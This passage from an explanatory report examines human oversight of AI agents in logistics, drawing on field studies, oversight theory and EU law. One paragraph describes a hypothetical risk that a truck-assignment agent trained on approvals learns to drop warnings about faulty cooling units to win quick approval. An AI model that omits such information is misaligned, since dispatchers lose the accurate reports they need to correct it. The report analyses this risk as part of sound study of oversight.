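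Sun and colleagues then changed the recommendations for orders that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that this cut overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. So a firm can sometimes use its workers' corrections to improve the software and reduce the need for further corrections. This favours supervision in the long run, but only for lasting knowledge, such as the fact that a jumper can be folded. Nobody can train a model on temporary facts such as a dock being blocked this morning.

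Other field studies have also had mixed results. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) concluded that letting store managers change automated stock orders could increase profit, because the managers had better information. In a 2022 field experiment by Liu and colleagues, an algorithm that restocked by itself did better than human buyers on both stockouts and stock levels, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022).

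Chen and colleagues offer a theory that makes sense of much of this. In their model, the person only sets a guardrail for the algorithm. Applied to stock orders, an upper limit gives

final order = min(agent's order, planner's cap).

If the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best decision as data accumulate, and the person's rule of thumb does not, the cap adds nothing once there is enough data. Chen and colleagues identify three conditions in which the cap can still help: the algorithm lacks relevant information, such as a competitor's price; it is built on the wrong kind of relationship between the quantities; or its data contain errors.

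The detergent warehouse illustrates the last of these. Suppose someone records last week's sales as 1,100 cases instead of 110. The agent moves its forecast halfway towards that figure, from 100 to 600, and its target becomes 3 × 600 + 60 = 1,860 cases. With 250 cases on hand or in transit, it orders 1,610. An order cap of 250 cases prevents most of the excess, although the warehouse still receives twice the 125 cases it needs. A planner who reviewed the order would probably catch and correct the error, but the cap applies to every order at any hour and takes none of the planner's time.

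Overrides can lose money even when the software and the planner are each competent, because parts of their plans may not work together. Suppose the planner usually orders 100 cases every week, while the software orders nothing one week and 200 cases the next to fill a truck. Either plan would supply the warehouse. But if the planner accepts the zero order in the first week, then is alarmed by the order for 200 in the second and orders the usual 100 instead, the warehouse ends the two weeks 100 cases short.

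Grand-Clément and Pauphilet express this with an adherence level θ between 0 and 1, which is how far the person follows the recommendation:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy.

If θ is the chance that the planner follows the software in a given week, the bad sequence has probability θ(1 − θ). That is 25% of fortnights at θ = 0.5 and 9% at θ = 0.9. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the software's recommendations can make the result far worse than either policy alone, though they also construct cases where the mixture beats both. They propose that software should account for the person's likely departures when choosing what to recommend. In this example, it might recommend 100 cases every week and forgo the full truck.

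Planners do not necessarily learn from experience which of their overrides are mistakes. A planner who always refuses a carrier that the agent recommends never finds out how that carrier would have performed. De Véricourt and Gurkan's theoretical work, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss, shows that even a rational person in this position may overrule a machine indefinitely. Managers can also discourage overrides. In experiments that *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* cites, managers were more likely to blame staff for rejecting an AI's advice, even when the staff were right. In a firm like that, planners who hold the final decision have a good reason to confirm whatever the agent recommends.

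The field studies support giving people the final decision on new products and on decisions that depend on physical details the software does not record. They give much less support to having a person review every order for a product with years of clean sales data. For such products, the merchants' changes cost the car-parts retailer money.

### Dividing the cases

If people add value in some cases and not in others, a firm could divide the cases. The planner would handle some from start to finish and the agent would handle the rest, with neither checking the other's work. De Rooij and colleagues propose this for air traffic control, where a controller would guide some flights and an automated system would guide others, each with full authority. They object to the usual arrangement, in which a computer proposes and a person approves, because checking a solution can take as long as finding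 one. Having a person watch the computer instead leaves that person passive.

Six professional controllers from the Maastricht centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, tried the idea in a simulator. Each worked for 90 minutes with 15 to 30 aircraft in the airspace at a time. As a flight approached, its colour suggested whether the controller or the automation should take it. The suggestions followed simple rules that differed between controllers. For example, one rule gave the automation all flights that needed little change in altitude, and another gave it a whole sector. Controllers could ignore the suggestions and could hand over or take back any flight at any time.

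Most controllers ignored the suggestions. Every controller delegated at least half of the traffic, and across the six runs they kept flights under manual control for only 23% of the flight time. Yet they issued 51% of the instructions to aircraft. They often took a flight back, gave it a shortcut that the automation could not give, and returned it. Of some 620 flights, controllers never took 235, and they held another 116 for a minute or less. In practice, they handled the difficult parts of individual flights themselves and left the quiet parts to the automation.

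The controllers remained responsible for every flight, including the automated ones, and had to resolve any conflict between one of their own aircraft and an automated one. All six said that they paid less attention to the automated flights. One was surprised by a conflict alert because he had not noticed the automated aircraft among "a sea of blue aircraft". de Rooij and colleagues attribute much of the controllers' monitoring to the limits of the automation, which could change altitudes but not headings and did not display its planned actions. They conclude that the automation must be able to handle its flights entirely, including resolving conflicts with the controller's aircraft, and that flights likely to affect each other should all be assigned to either the controller or the automation.

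The simulation had no wind, radio calls or emergencies, and six people are too few to show whether the arrangement is safer or more efficient than ordinary supervision. The study still gives a planning desk a good idea of what to resolve first.

A firm would have to assign each whole case, such as all orders for a product or all deliveries for a customer, to either the agent or a planner, because having the agent forecast and the planner confirm would bring back the old approval queue. The results from the car-parts retailer suggest giving growing products to planners and products with a long sales history to the agent, although none of these studies tested such a split.

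Stock orders are fairly easy to separate, unless two products compete for the same shelf space or budget. Truck loads are harder to separate because a planner and an agent planning different trucks from the same terminal may both book the same dock or driver for the same time. Dividing the work by terminal would avoid many of these clashes. For the rest, the firm needs a rule for deciding whose plan changes. Researchers in air traffic control have proposed moving whichever flight the change would affect less, and a terminal could do the same with trucks.

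A routine container can also become difficult during the day if customs stops it. Someone then has to take it over explicitly, as the controllers took over flights with a click. The controllers returned flights once the hard part was over, and a planner could do the same with the container once customs had released it.

Responsibility is the hardest thing to divide. If the planner must still answer for the agent's loads, they are still supervising them, probably with less attention than before. If nobody watches those loads during the day, the firm is relying on guardrails and later checks. The planner who knows about the forklift at dock 3 will keep their own trucks away from that dock, but the agent will still send trucks there unless the planner remembers to tell it.

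## The case that naming a supervisor is not enough

Human supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise a bad decision and change it, whether they approve each load or watch an agent assign them. Sceptics doubt that people do this reliably. They add that an ineffective supervisor can be worse than none, because managers and regulators may stop worrying about the software once someone is assigned to watch it.

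### Green's critique

The best-known version of this argument is about governments. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

A rule against fully automated decisions is easy to get around. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green points out that, read literally, the rule no longer applies once a clerk clicks "approve" on every case.

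Discretion gives officials more influence, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction. They frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A general instruction to trust the software less might have helped the police but would not have helped the judges.

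Policies that call for "meaningful" input usually mean that the official should be free to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges are already free to disagree, that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that automation bias persists even after training. In one study, however, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green mentions this study but considers most of the evidence negative.

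Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is part of what makes supervision difficult.

Green's second objection is that a duty of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court also worried about the tool's accuracy, which leaving the decision to judges did not improve.

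Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

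Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. The agency would first explain in writing why the use is acceptable and why the algorithm suits the decision. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, from experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would track how staff respond to the algorithm, including when they override it.

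The algorithm's role would depend on how far the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

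A detergent order needs little discretion, so a well-tested agent could place it under light supervision. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Choosing which hospital receives the only truckload of a scarce medicine needs far more discretion, so people should do it even if the agent is very good. A firm has no voters to approve its plans, but it could ask a board that includes drivers and dispatchers to review them.

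### Incentives to approve

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of current agents makes oversight even harder. Users want the work finished but also have to check the agent's steps. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop reading them closely. It also produces plans, reasoning and messages to other agents faster than anyone can review them. In the coding research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

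Commercial incentives do little to correct this. Developers largely measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, so quick approvals look like success even if nobody has read the proposals. Employers who set output targets give staff another reason to approve.

Training an agent on approvals could make supervision worse. Suppose a vendor trains a truck-assignment agent by counting each approval as a success. A dispatcher approves "Load 214 to truck 17, arriving on time" in two seconds. When the message adds that the truck's cooling unit may be faulty, the dispatcher stops to ask questions and sometimes refuses. The agent could learn to leave the warning out, and its shorter messages would make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but do not measure how often it occurs.

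A logistics firm could create a similar loop without retraining anything. If it follows the gradual transition that Gieger and Metzger suggest but measures the agent's accuracy by how often planners agree with it, the agent will gain more freedom when planners are too tired to object.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. They also recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and avoid choosing a supervisor who benefits when the agent's proposals go through, which would rule out a dispatcher whose bonus depends on the number of loads sent.

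Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They think better explanations would help but would not eliminate fatigue, and that a mistaken explanation can mislead users. Their argument about adaptation is plausible, but it rests partly on users' own accounts of losing concentration, and much of the evidence on agents comes from coding.

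### Courts, code and trucks

Green's claim that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases is too strong for logistics, where the field studies of overrides had mixed results.

Dispatchers may well get better results than judges. A dispatcher usually knows by evening whether a load arrived on time, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Punctual delivery at low cost is also a clearer goal, and easier to measure, than a fair balance between public safety and a person's liberty. But a dispatcher still never sees how a rejected assignment would have turned out.

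Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. That includes a planner who approves or rejects a load, but not one who sets rules in advance, as Van Berkel's planners did with delivery windows.

The comparison with coding is also loose. An agent's code can be long and have no single correct form, while a truck assignment fits on one line. Ordinary software can check parts of the assignment, such as whether the driver has enough legal hours left. But a dispatcher may face hundreds of assignments a day, and some are harder to undo than bad code, because a developer can often restore an earlier version, while the hours a truck spends driving to the wrong depot are lost.

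The concern about blame carries over to logistics more easily, because it depends on how managers behave and not on the type of software. A carrier could buy an agent that plans impossible schedules, name a dispatcher as its supervisor and discipline that dispatcher when deliveries are late. Green's demand for evidence before adoption also makes sense here, because we cannot predict from results in courts and coding how well a particular carrier's dispatchers will supervise an agent.

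### Four conditions for effective oversight

A more hopeful reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and conclude that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose a dispatcher supervises an agent that assigns loads to 60 trucks. At one o'clock, the agent assigns truck 17 to collect chilled vaccines at two. The driver had phoned that morning to say the truck's cooling unit kept cutting out, but nobody entered this in the system.

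Causal power means being able to make a difference, so the dispatcher needs a way to take the vaccines off truck 17 before it leaves. A "cancel" button does not provide this if the agent replans ten minutes later and gives the load back to the same truck. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". The coordinators in the on-the-loop disaster game had a similar problem, because players mostly ignored their chat messages. A real option can also come too late. If the agent assigns the load at one minute to two, the dispatcher may not have time to cancel it.

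Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The dispatcher needs to know that the vaccines must stay cold, that truck 17 may not keep them cold, and that truck 31 is free and has a working cooling unit. They also need some way to get information the agent lacks, which here means hearing about the driver's call. They do not need to know exactly how the agent weighs distance against waiting time.

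Someone with self-control can choose an action and carry it through, but a dispatcher in the eleventh hour of a shift may see a warning and fail to respond to it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. If so, telling the supervisor to concentrate will not solve the problem, and the employer has to change the job.

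The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. Moving the vaccines to truck 31 may make another delivery 40 minutes late, so a dispatcher with a bonus for punctuality might leave them on truck 17 and hope its cooling unit holds out. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify decisions can make people more careful, but that having to file a report after every override may lead them to avoid overriding at all.

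In this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and adding fitting intentions makes their oversight effective. This answers Green's concern about scapegoats. If nobody told the dispatcher that the cooling unit was faulty, the dispatcher lacked epistemic access and is not responsible for the spoiled vaccines, even if their contract names them as the supervisor. Several people can also share responsibility, so a manager who knew about the fault and could have grounded the truck is still responsible after appointing a dispatcher.

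The four conditions define effective oversight but do not show how often firms achieve it. Sterz and colleagues describe the existing evidence as mixed, and they deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague because different jobs need different amounts. This leaves room for Green's proposal. A carrier could use the conditions to decide what to test, and launch the agent only after its dispatchers pass.

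### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and engineers have developed a related idea, meaningful human control, which began in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Calvert, 2025) builds on two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons. The tracing condition requires that at least one person can control the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does.

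For the truck-assignment agent, the relevant reasons include the hospital's need for cold vaccines, the dispatcher's wish to use truck 31, the carrier's wish to save fuel and the public's interest in rested drivers. Calvert distinguishes "proximal" reasons, which concern how a system carries out a task, such as the dispatcher's preference for truck 31, from "distal" ones, which concern why it follows a given strategy, such as the public's interest in road safety. An agent that considers only distance and deadlines would fail the tracking condition, because it would send the vaccines on truck 17 even if everyone involved had good reason to object.

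To check the tracing condition, the carrier would look for someone who could have prevented the mistake and was responsible for doing so. That person might be the dispatcher, the engineer who gave the system no field for vehicle faults, or the manager who decided to run it without one. If the dispatcher could not see faults, the engineer thought dispatchers would handle them, and the manager never asked, then none of the three would have been in meaningful control, even though they all had relevant titles.

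Sterz and colleagues focus on the person who oversees the agent, whereas meaningful human control also covers the agent's behaviour and people far from the dispatch desk, so it can exist when nobody is watching. For example, a guardrail that blocks chilled loads from any truck without a recent temperature reading would still enforce a decision people made earlier, even at three in the morning. Calvert cites weapons researchers who call a similar approach "boxed autonomy" because people confine the system to set limits.

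The idea is still hard to apply. Calvert acknowledges that it began as a philosophical concept with too little practical guidance. Researchers on automated driving have proposed a way to score how much meaningful control each person involved can exert, but a carrier would have to adapt the method to dispatching.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act goes beyond requiring a named supervisor, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances require, the person in charge must be able to:

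- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together these duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues recommend. They object, however, that the list in Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. In the vaccine example, the input was the problem, because the agent had no record of the faulty cooling unit. Sterz and colleagues also find little in the text about the supervisor's intentions.

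Most decisions about goods fall outside these rules. An agent that orders far too much detergent may cost the firm a lot of money, but it does not threaten anybody's rights. But according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the high-risk employment category includes allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. The table applies the categories to logistics.

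| Use | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Reordering stock | Not high-risk |
| Matching loads to trucks by location and capacity | Probably not high-risk |
| Giving drivers loads according to their punctuality or how often they accept work | High-risk |
| Monitoring or rating drivers and warehouse staff | High-risk |
| Acting as a safety component in the management of road traffic | High-risk |
| Safety functions in warehouse machinery | Mainly a matter for machinery law |

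In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarified which software counts as a safety component. It excludes software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, if those purposes are unrelated to safety. Software whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can add AI requirements under machinery law instead.

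Leaving the final decision with a dispatcher would not take a driver-rating agent out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not change the purpose that makes a system high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Having one agent rate the drivers and another assign the loads would not necessarily help either, because the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. The guidelines were published as a draft in May, so these details may change.

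The duties in Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The July regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A carrier that installs a driver-rating agent in 2026 and never substantially redesigns it might therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

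A separate law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, imposes duties on delivery platforms. According to the Commission's summary, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), people who work through platforms gain rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

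Under Articles 10 and 11 of the directive, a platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing this work, which partly protects the intentions that the AI Act barely addresses. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. A courier who disputes such a decision can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

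These rights depend on national laws, which most member states have yet to pass. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries with the required laws on the day before: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, both put the final number at four, and the tags on Haász's article suggest that the fourth was Lithuania. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, reported that Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill.

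## Does a supervisor keep the efficiency gain?

EU law will require some firms to appoint a competent supervisor, and many others will choose to appoint one. All of these firms need to know whether the agent still saves money once they pay someone to supervise it.

People often confuse two comparisons. Comparing the supervised agent with planners who work without an agent shows whether the efficiency gain survives, while comparing it with the same agent unsupervised shows whether the supervisor is worth the money. If an unsupervised agent saves €3 an order compared with planners, and a supervisor costs 50 cents an order more than the mistakes they prevent, the firm still saves €2.50 an order with the supervisor but would save the full €3 without one.

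### When a review pays

A review pays if the losses it prevents exceed the harm it does plus the cost of the reviewer's time. Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error. Reviewers also change some decisions that were fine, so let w be the share of good decisions they wrongly change and h the cost of each such change. If c is the cost of the reviewer's time per decision, the review pays when

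e·d·L > (1 − e)·w·h + c.

In an invented example, a dispatcher reviews every truck assignment an agent makes. The agent gets 2% of loads wrong, and each error costs €400, mostly in wasted driving. The dispatcher needlessly changes 5% of the good assignments, at €20 each, and spends two minutes on each load, which costs €1.50 at €45 an hour. The firm gains €1.52 a load from the review if the dispatcher catches half of the errors, but loses €0.48 if the dispatcher catches only a quarter. To break even, the dispatcher has to catch about 31% of them.

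The table varies the example, with all amounts in euros per load.

| Situation | Losses prevented | Needless changes | Reviewer's time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher catches half of the errors | 4.00 | 0.98 | 1.50 | +1.52 |
| Dispatcher catches a quarter | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.50 | −0.48 |
| Dispatcher catches half, but the agent errs on only 1% of loads | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.50 | −0.49 |
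| Dispatcher catches half, but changes 20% of good assignments | 4.00 | 3.92 | 1.50 | −1.42 |
| Dispatcher catches a quarter, the agent errs on 1%, and each error costs €4,000 | 10.00 | 0.99 | 1.50 | +7.51 |

Halving the agent's error rate turns a profitable review into a loss, even though the dispatcher is as good as before. A firm that keeps improving its agent should therefore expect that checking every load will eventually stop being worthwhile. But a vaccine carrier can still save money by having a mediocre reviewer check a very reliable agent, because one spoiled load costs so much.

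Unnecessary changes can matter as much as missed errors. A dispatcher who changes a fifth of the good assignments cancels nearly all the savings from correcting bad ones, not counting the cost of the dispatcher's time.

A firm can also choose which decisions to review. Suppose the agent assigns 1,000 loads a day, 20 of them wrongly, and a simple check picks out 200 loads that include 15 of the errors. A dispatcher who catches half of the errors they see gains the firm €1,520 by reviewing everything, but €2,515 by reviewing only the 200. Reviewing only the 200 catches fewer errors, but it saves most of the review time and leaves most of the good assignments alone.

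The formula treats every decision separately, so it undervalues a review that leads to a lasting correction, like the one to Van Berkel's delivery windows. It also requires a value for d, which few firms are likely to have because nobody counts the errors that reviewers miss. A firm could estimate d by adding some deliberately bad assignments to a trial run.

### An inventory game played five ways

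The Beer Game experiments had no supervisor, but the classroom study by Baek and colleagues allows both comparisons in a logistics task. Its 69 participants each played up to three games based on real H&M clothing sales. Swimwear arrived as soon as it was ordered, and blazers arrived after one period. Trousers also took one period, but each order had a one in four chance of never arriving, and the screen kept counting lost orders as in transit.

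The researchers randomly assigned each participant a different arrangement for each game. They also ran the agent alone 100 times per game and the fixed ordering rule once per game, since the rule always gives the same answer. The score is the share of the maximum profit, as in the detergent example.

| Arrangement | Who decides the order | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | The fixed rule | 0.376 |
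| Rule advises | The person, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Agent alone | The agent | 0.482 |
| Guided agent | The agent, with written guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Agent advises | The person, after reading the agent's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |

Many planners already work with a rule that advises them, so the score for people advised by the rule, 0.466, is a fair baseline for measuring the efficiency gain. The agent alone scored 0.016 higher, the guided agent 0.002 lower, and people advised by the agent 0.068 higher. On these averages, the gain disappeared when people supervised the agent and grew much larger when they made the final decision. However, the agent's 0.016 gain is smaller than the baseline's 0.025 margin of error, so the agent alone may not have been better than people advised by the rule.

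Baek and colleagues tested four of the differences, and all four were statistically significant. People did better with the agent's advice than with only the rule's, and better when they made the final decision than when they guided the agent. People advised by the rule also did better than the rule alone, and people advised by the agent did better than the agent alone.

The researchers did not test whether the agent did worse with guidance than without it. The gap is 0.018, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.446 to 0.482 with guidance, 0.475 to 0.489 without), so guidance may have done slight harm or made no difference. The game does give good evidence that final decisions work better than occasional guidance.

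These scores don't account for the participants' time. Someone who makes the final decision must act in every period, while someone who guides the agent acts in one period out of four. If each action costs €1.50, 52 weekly decisions cost €78 a year and 13 rounds of guidance cost €19.50. The final-decision role scored 0.07 more than guidance. On a product that could earn €10,000 a year, that gain is worth €700, far more than the extra €58.50 in cost. On a product that could earn €500, it is worth only €35. If the classroom result carried over to a firm, people should make the final decision for products that could earn more than about €840 a year and let the agent decide the rest. Alibaba has a million combinations of product and warehouse, and many of them probably fall below that amount.

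### Where people improved the orders

The trousers game shows most clearly what a person can add. The rule cannot detect lost orders, so its recommendations were too low. The agent noticed lost orders in a similar run without people, where the rule counted 936 units of a strap top as on hand or on the way and recommended ordering none. The agent worked out that several shipments were long overdue, wrote them off, estimated the true figure at 390 and ordered 210. But it did not always catch lost orders, and in the later periods of the trousers game, participants regularly ordered more than it recommended.

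With blazers, participants ordered less than the agent advised in summer and more as autumn approached. In all three games, they also tended to depart from its advice just after a jump in demand. Some of those changes may have been overreactions, but the agent was prone to overreacting too. In one run without people, average demand stayed at about 100, but the agent treated a single week of 145 as a lasting increase and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Customers bought 115 that week and 63 four weeks later.

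So people were adding the same kind of judgement about seasons, trends and missing deliveries that the agent was already making. Baek and colleagues argue that this still helps, because a person and an agent that reason similarly make some different mistakes. If so, the benefit should shrink as agents improve, since there will be fewer mistakes for a person to catch.

The benefit already varied by product. The researchers compared people who had the agent's advice with whichever scored higher, people using only the rule or the agent alone. The advised players scored 0.048 more with swimwear and 0.022 more with trousers, but 0.012 less with blazers, where the agent alone did well. Only the swimwear result clearly differs from zero.

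An average can also hide who benefits. Weak players might copy the agent while strong players ignore it. The average would then rise, although nobody had done better than both the agent and their own unaided effort. No participant played the same game with and without the agent's advice, so the researchers could not check this person by person. Instead they proved a lower bound. Let F(t) be the share of people for whom neither their own score with the rule nor the agent's score is above t. Let G(t) be the share who score t or less when the agent advises them. Then

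share of people who benefit ≥ the largest value of F(t) − G(t).

Suppose that 80% of people could score no more than 0.50 by either route alone, but only 30% score 0.50 or less with the agent's advice. Then at least 50% of people must have gained from working with the agent. In the experiment, this lower bound on the share who gained was about 60% for swimwear, 30% for blazers and 36% for trousers. But each game had only about 20 players per arrangement, so luck could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, which makes the swimwear figure convincing and the other two less so.

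### Why guidance did so little

Participants who guided the agent often knew what was wrong. One wrote, "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders". This advice was correct, but it left the agent to decide which orders to write off and how much more to order. Advice may also come late, because a participant who spots a missing delivery just after one pause can't intervene until the next, and the agent repeats its mistake in the meantime.

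A participant with the final decision could type a larger number. This probably explains much of the difference between the two roles, and a better form of guidance could reduce that difference. In the detergent warehouse, for example, a supervisor who can mark a shipment as lost corrects the agent's total exactly.

Baek and colleagues likewise write that stronger models, better ways of turning a person's intentions into actions, or more frequent and structured guidance could narrow the gap in their result or even reverse it. The paper's tests without people used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and considerably stronger ones have appeared since. A stronger model should understand guidance better and need less of it. A firm choosing between the two roles should therefore repeat the comparison with its own agent rather than assume that the result of 0.534 against 0.464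 will continue to hold.

### Guiding a fleet of unmanned vehicles

Guidance worked much better in an older simulation of military vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues asked 31 people to supervise two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets, and destroy the hostile ones once the operator gave permission.

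The vehicles divided the tasks by auction, similar to how Van Berkel's truck agents settled their conflicts. Each vehicle bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. The system could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. But when a vehicle had time to search, it looked only four steps ahead, because the calculation grows exponentially with the length of the path. It could therefore neglect distant areas.

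Operators could correct this without steering the vehicles themselves. The map showed in grey where undiscovered targets might be, and an operator could right-click on an area to create a search task there, with a priority and a time window. The vehicles then allocated the task among themselves. Operators could also drag a task into a proposed schedule to see what would happen. If the vehicles had too little time or fuel, the task moved back out of the schedule.

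In ten-minute sessions, operators saw a flashing button every 30, 45 or 120 seconds that offered an improved plan. Nine of the 31 participants regularly examined the plans when prompted and changed about 30% of those plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or most of the time. Cummings and colleagues compared the nine with one operator who accepted every plan and never added a search task.

The nine found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20% more at every replanning interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground when new plans came every 30 or 45 seconds. That advantage disappeared at 120 seconds because the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground too. Less frequent replanning probably left them more time to search. Some of the operators' apparent skill may have been compensation for a system that changed its plans too often.

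Guidance had no measurable effect on the tracking of targets or the destruction of hostile ones. The vehicles already tracked the targets between 79% and 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Tracking also depends on rapid calculation, to which people can contribute little.

The 50% figure is the best case, from an unusually cooperative group. The researchers selected the nine after the experiment because they had worked with the planner as instructed. The nine had also performed better than the others. A firm that turns 31 dispatchers into supervisors will also have to rely on any who don't cooperate with the planner. Cummings and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which operators who refused to work with the automation could worsen the whole system's performance and increase their own workload.

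These operators also did more than supervise, since they had to approve each new plan before the vehicles received it. They decided which tasks the plan included, while the vehicles assigned the tasks among themselves and chose the routes. Carriers could divide the work in the same way. A dispatcher who expects a customer to have pallets to collect would add the collection to the plan, and the agent would choose the truck and the time.

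Guidance here was more specific than in the inventory game, and the operator saw its effect sooner, within seconds. This may be why guidance helped with the vehicles but had no visible effect on the inventory orders, although the tasks, people and planners also differed.

### Routes and drivers in German retail

Two studies of working German retail logistics firms had differing results. Loske and Klumpp (2021), in *Human-AI collaboration in route planning*, measured the efficiency of delivery depots with data envelopment analysis, which rates each depot by how much it delivers for the resources it uses, relative to the best performers. The two depots that made full use of AI routing were more efficient.

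This favours handing the routes over to software, but two depots are a very small sample, and they may also have had shorter distances, newer trucks or better managers. The definition of efficiency also depends partly on whom the researcher asks. When Loske and Klumpp included managers' priorities in the calculation, the sales managers' view of route planning outweighed the logistics managers' view, which suggests these firms cared a great deal about service to the shops.

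Loske and Klumpp also found an advantage for human discretion inside the truck. Their *Intelligent and efficient?* (2021) compared 90 professional drivers who supplied shops. Some drove trucks without assistance systems such as cruise control, some had systems they could switch off, and some had systems they could not. The drivers who could switch the systems off were the most efficient.

Drivers who could not switch the systems off used them more, but they also worked around them by flooring the accelerator or braking manually to override the cruise control, which raised diesel consumption and costs. Whether these drivers had intended to use the systems made no difference to how much they used them, whereas drivers who had a choice used the systems if they had meant to.

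The University of Göttingen's *Artificial intelligence as a co-driver* (2021), a press release about the study, describes the drivers who had no off switch as relying on fully automated decisions. However, they were still driving, with their feet on the pedals. The study therefore compares two ways of assisting a driver and cannot show how a truck would perform if nobody could overrule its decisions.

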